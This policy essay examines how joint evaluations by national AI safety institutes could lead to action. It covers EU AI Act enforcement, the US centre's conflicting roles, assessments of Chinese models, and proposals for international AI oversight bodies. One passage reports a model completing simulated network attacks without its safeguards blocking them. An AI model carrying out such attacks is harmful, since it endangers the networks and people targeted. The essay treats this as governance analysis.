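If the British, Japanese and European institutes tested a new American model and jointly found that it had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, the finding would not by itself oblige anyone to act. The Network is a forum for testers and is not backed by a treaty, so any legal consequences would have to come from national or European law. Among the Network's members, the EU probably has the strongest powers to respond.

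### What could the European Commission do?

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office run its own evaluation of a general-purpose model, either to check whether a company is obeying the Act or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. An alert from the EU's panel of scientists is the most likely trigger, but the AI Office doesn't need one, so a joint finding by the institutes could persuade it to start an evaluation.

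The Commission could then demand far more access than METR or Apollo has had. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets it demand access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and anything else the company's employees can use. The Commission can also make the company switch off its logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try. A company that refuses access risks a fine.

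The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous year. This guards against evaluators who are biased toward the companies, but it may also count against the people who know the models best.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request extra safeguards if an Article 92 evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates if it has preliminary evidence that the company broke the law.

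The British and Japanese results could give the Commission a good reason to investigate, but it would still need its own evaluation before it could request safeguards on this basis. Drug regulators would call this reliance at most, well short of mutual recognition.

These powers are also new, as the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They fit automated AI research badly because recalling a model from the European market would not stop an American company from using it internally.

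### Would a foreign laboratory's test count?

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets testing bodies outside the EU do the work of European ones if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the same or equivalent requirements. EU lawmakers asked the Commission to pursue such agreements in the Act's preamble (Recital 127).

However, Article 39 is in the chapter on high-risk AI systems, such as face recognition, and general-purpose models are covered in a separate chapter. The testing bodies it covers check whether a product meets the Act's requirements, not what a model can do. A Japanese laboratory might one day certify a face recognition system for sale in Europe, but Article 39 would give no legal weight to the laboratory's finding about automated AI research.

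The European side of this system is also unfinished. When the European Union amended the Act in 2026, it cited delays in writing the technical standards and in setting up national arrangements for these checks.

### What would the company have to do?

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise to decide whether a general-purpose model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead with it, but they write the criteria themselves. A joint finding would be evidence for that decision, which the company would still make.

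The code does give some weight to agreement between testers. It expects evaluations to be reproducible, and one way to show this is to have an independent third party repeat them. A signatory would find it harder to dismiss a result that two institutes shared than a result from only one. Signatories also have to send the AI Office a report on each model before release, including any outside evaluations.

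Companies normally have to let independent evaluators test the model too. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the company cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception is a little worrying because a company that didn't want outside testers might not look very hard. National institutes could make this exception difficult to use by offering to do the tests.

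A company could accept every number in a joint finding and still deny that the model had crossed the company's threshold, since most of these thresholds refer to the company's own staff or progress.

In the United States, the national centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, but the government can also restrict access to models. In June 2026, it allowed only citizens to access Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. An American president would not need a joint finding to impose such a restriction, though one shared with allies might make it easier to defend abroad.

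### The American centre has two jobs

The American centre, now called CAISI, tests AI models and also promotes American interests. According to NIST, its mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

This would put the centre's staff in an awkward position if a joint test showed that an American model had crossed a threshold. Signing the finding might give the European Commission grounds to act against an American company, and the centre is supposed to resist such action. Its staff could agree with the measurements and still have a reason to argue over the wording.

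Aviation authorities have similar conflicts of interest, but EASA can examine an American aircraft itself if it has doubts. A foreign institute that doubted CAISI's result for an unreleased model would need the developer's permission to check it.

The centre may also be becoming less independent of politicians. In October, Reuters cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which runs the centre. The move could make the centre's results more useful to the people who decide AI policy, but foreign governments may find those results less credible.

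The government's new vocabulary is a smaller obstacle. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a nationwide halt to flights. The centre now uses "super intelligence" (SI) in technical work too, including a draft guide to measuring "SI-driven uplift", or how much a model helps the people who use it (NIST is taking comments until February 2027). Calling an ordinary model "super intelligence" in a joint report would suggest a conclusion that nobody had tested.

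### What did the centre find about GLM-5.2?

The centre has published assessments of several Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July under the centre's old name, is a more detailed example. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had released GLM-5.2 in June for anyone to download. The centre judged it probably the most capable open model at the time. Overall it was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and at hacking it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old.

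| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (software, secret) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench (hacking, public) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

The centre tried to be fair. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It used Z.ai's prompt on the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it.

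Z.ai would most want to dispute a result that rests on a secret test. It had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did much worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a secret test that the centre wrote itself. GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 may have learned from public questions that appeared in its training data, or PortBench may measure something different. Z.ai cannot tell which, because it cannot see PortBench's questions.

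UK AISI's results support part of the assessment. It gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks and also found the model comparable to Opus 4.6. Two institutes using different tests therefore put the same model at about the same level, which is a better check than most of the Network's joint exercises provided.

But they described the result very differently. The American report emphasised that GLM-5.2 was well behind the best American models. UK AISI emphasised that the gap had shrunk, from between six and ten months in its 2025 tests to about four. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) also focused on the shrinking gap. The Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026), published two weeks after the American assessment, praised the model's ranking in "international comprehensive tests". These statements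 can all be true, so governments can share a measurement and still describe it very differently.

### A joint result on another Chinese model

The British and American institutes then assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, one week after the model came out and a few days before Moonshot planned to let people download it. The assessment was a joint conclusion about a named model, which the Network's exercises had not produced.

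Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, badly defended networks by itself once somebody gave it a way in.

The two institutes did not give separate measurements, so readers cannot tell whether either one checked the other's work. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also changed without explanation, from 21.4% (with a standard error of 0.9 points) in the American report to 24% in the joint one.

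The institutes set no threshold and recommended no action. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the result as proof that America was still ahead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also reported that Kimi K3 had set a new standard for open models and that its safeguards had not blocked the attacks. If a government worries about who can use a model, the safeguards' failure matters more than which country is ahead.

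### New promises and appeals

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

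A joint finding might not trigger even the promise to share alerts. A model breaking into a hospital's computers is obviously an incident, but a finding that a model can do the work of AI researchers might not count as one, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further and asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal commits nobody, and in February the United States had voted against even a UN panel that writes reports.

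China prefers to work through bodies open to every country. In July 2025, its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, recommended a UN-centred system. It also complained that some countries were using export controls to gain an advantage, which left less room for cooperation.

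China has an obvious interest in this argument, since American export controls limit the chips it can buy. But any country outside the Network could reasonably complain about who takes part. The Network's members can publish findings about Chinese models without first letting any Chinese institute check the work.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Several researchers have proposed new institutions that would give findings more force. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggested an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits them for aviation safety. It would work in four steps:

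1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing advanced AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into law, and its own regulator applies them to companies.
3. The organisation checks each country's oversight and certifies the countries that meet the standards.
4. Members refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and may stop selling those countries advanced chips.

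Members might also have to put the import ban into their own laws to keep their certificates. A country that broke the rules would be punished unless governments acted together to prevent it, whereas usually they have to act together to impose a punishment.

Another advantage of the plan for the United States and China is that their companies would deal with regulators from their own countries. Trager and colleagues worried that governments might use an international inspectorate to steal technology.

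Members seem unlikely to carry out the threat against an important country. American AI is part of office software, phones and search engines almost everywhere, so a small country that banned it would mostly hurt itself. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of countries and expanding it. If the group included the whole EU, losing access to its market would be expensive. That might bring in a medium-sized country, but probably not the United States or China unless at least one of them had already joined.

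Certification would also be weak evidence about any particular model. The US aviation authority was one of the most respected in the world when it approved the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software later contributed to two fatal crashes.

### Inspecting AI projects

Belfield (2024) proposed an agency closer to the IAEA in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies would first have to tell their own governments about any training run above a set amount of computing. An International AI Agency would then grow out of the existing network of institutes, starting with joint evaluations. It would also help governments agree on safeguards, monitor whether countries follow them, and eventually try out inspections of data centres.

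The incentive would be access to the most advanced chips. Under a separate agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import them. Auditors could also send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

Belfield thinks the comparison with nuclear energy works because training an advanced model takes equipment that few companies can make and huge, visible buildings. Each good that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The largest training run of 2030 might use 5 gigawatts, as much as the biggest nuclear power stations produce.

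The nuclear comparison deserves scepticism because the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls as researchers find better methods, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as they are today. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or companies could spread their training over many sites. A model that automated AI research would make better algorithms more likely, so the agency's measure would become less reliable when governments most needed it.

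Defenders could reply that inspectors could use the chips to find the large projects and then test the models directly, rather than judging a model by its chips. Running thousands of AI researchers would also take a great many chips, even with better algorithms. This reply is fair as long as the most dangerous work needs large data centres. It does not help with a finished model that somebody has copied, because inspectors cannot seal every hard disk.

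The politics are even harder. An IAEA for AI would need its strongest powers over the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based. Both are among the countries the IAEA can inspect least because, as two of the five nuclear powers, they offer it only selected facilities for inspection.

The United States and China might each accept inspections to find out what the other was doing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with some missiles. But the offer of chips means little to the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips, and China may see the offer as no different from the existing export controls.

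### Letting the institutes write standards

Kristina Fort made a more modest proposal in a September 2024 paper, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety*. Fort argued that AI safety institutes were well placed to help write international standards because they have technical staff and belong to governments. The work could involve the countries that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit, those countries plus China, or the whole world, and all three efforts could run at once.

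A standard binds people only if a law or contract requires them to follow it, which is the main weakness of this approach. A health ministry buying an AI system could insist on a test done to the standard, for example, and the AI Act already relies on technical standards for high-risk systems. The Network's July guide to automated tests could serve as a first draft of the standard.

Speed is a more serious problem, as the EU's late standards show. The United States aims to dominate international standards, which will not speed up agreement, and China also wants influence over them. Governments might still find it easier to agree on how to report a score than on what score should stop a release.

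### Allies first, or everyone?

A small group of allies could start recognising one another's AI tests fairly soon. Britain and the United States produced their Kimi K3 result within a week, and allies can more easily share secret test questions and unreleased models. The countries whose aviation authorities reached agreements also had similar rules and years of experience with each other's work.

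An allied finding about a Chinese model would probably convince few people in Beijing, however careful the tests were. A group that depended on American cooperation would also struggle to publish an unwelcome finding about an American model.

A universal body would have more legitimacy than the allied group, and it would include the other country whose companies are most likely to cross a threshold. But it could stall, as the IPCC has, if it needed every member's consent, and developers would be reluctant to show their best models to inspectors from a rival country. The allied group looks more realistic for findings about new models, while a wider body could work on definitions and methods.

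American and Chinese institutes could usefully test the same model without a treaty. Both can already download GLM-5.2, run the same public tests on it and publish their results without revealing secrets. If the scores differed, they could compare their programs, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Llama. This would not help with models that companies do not release for download.
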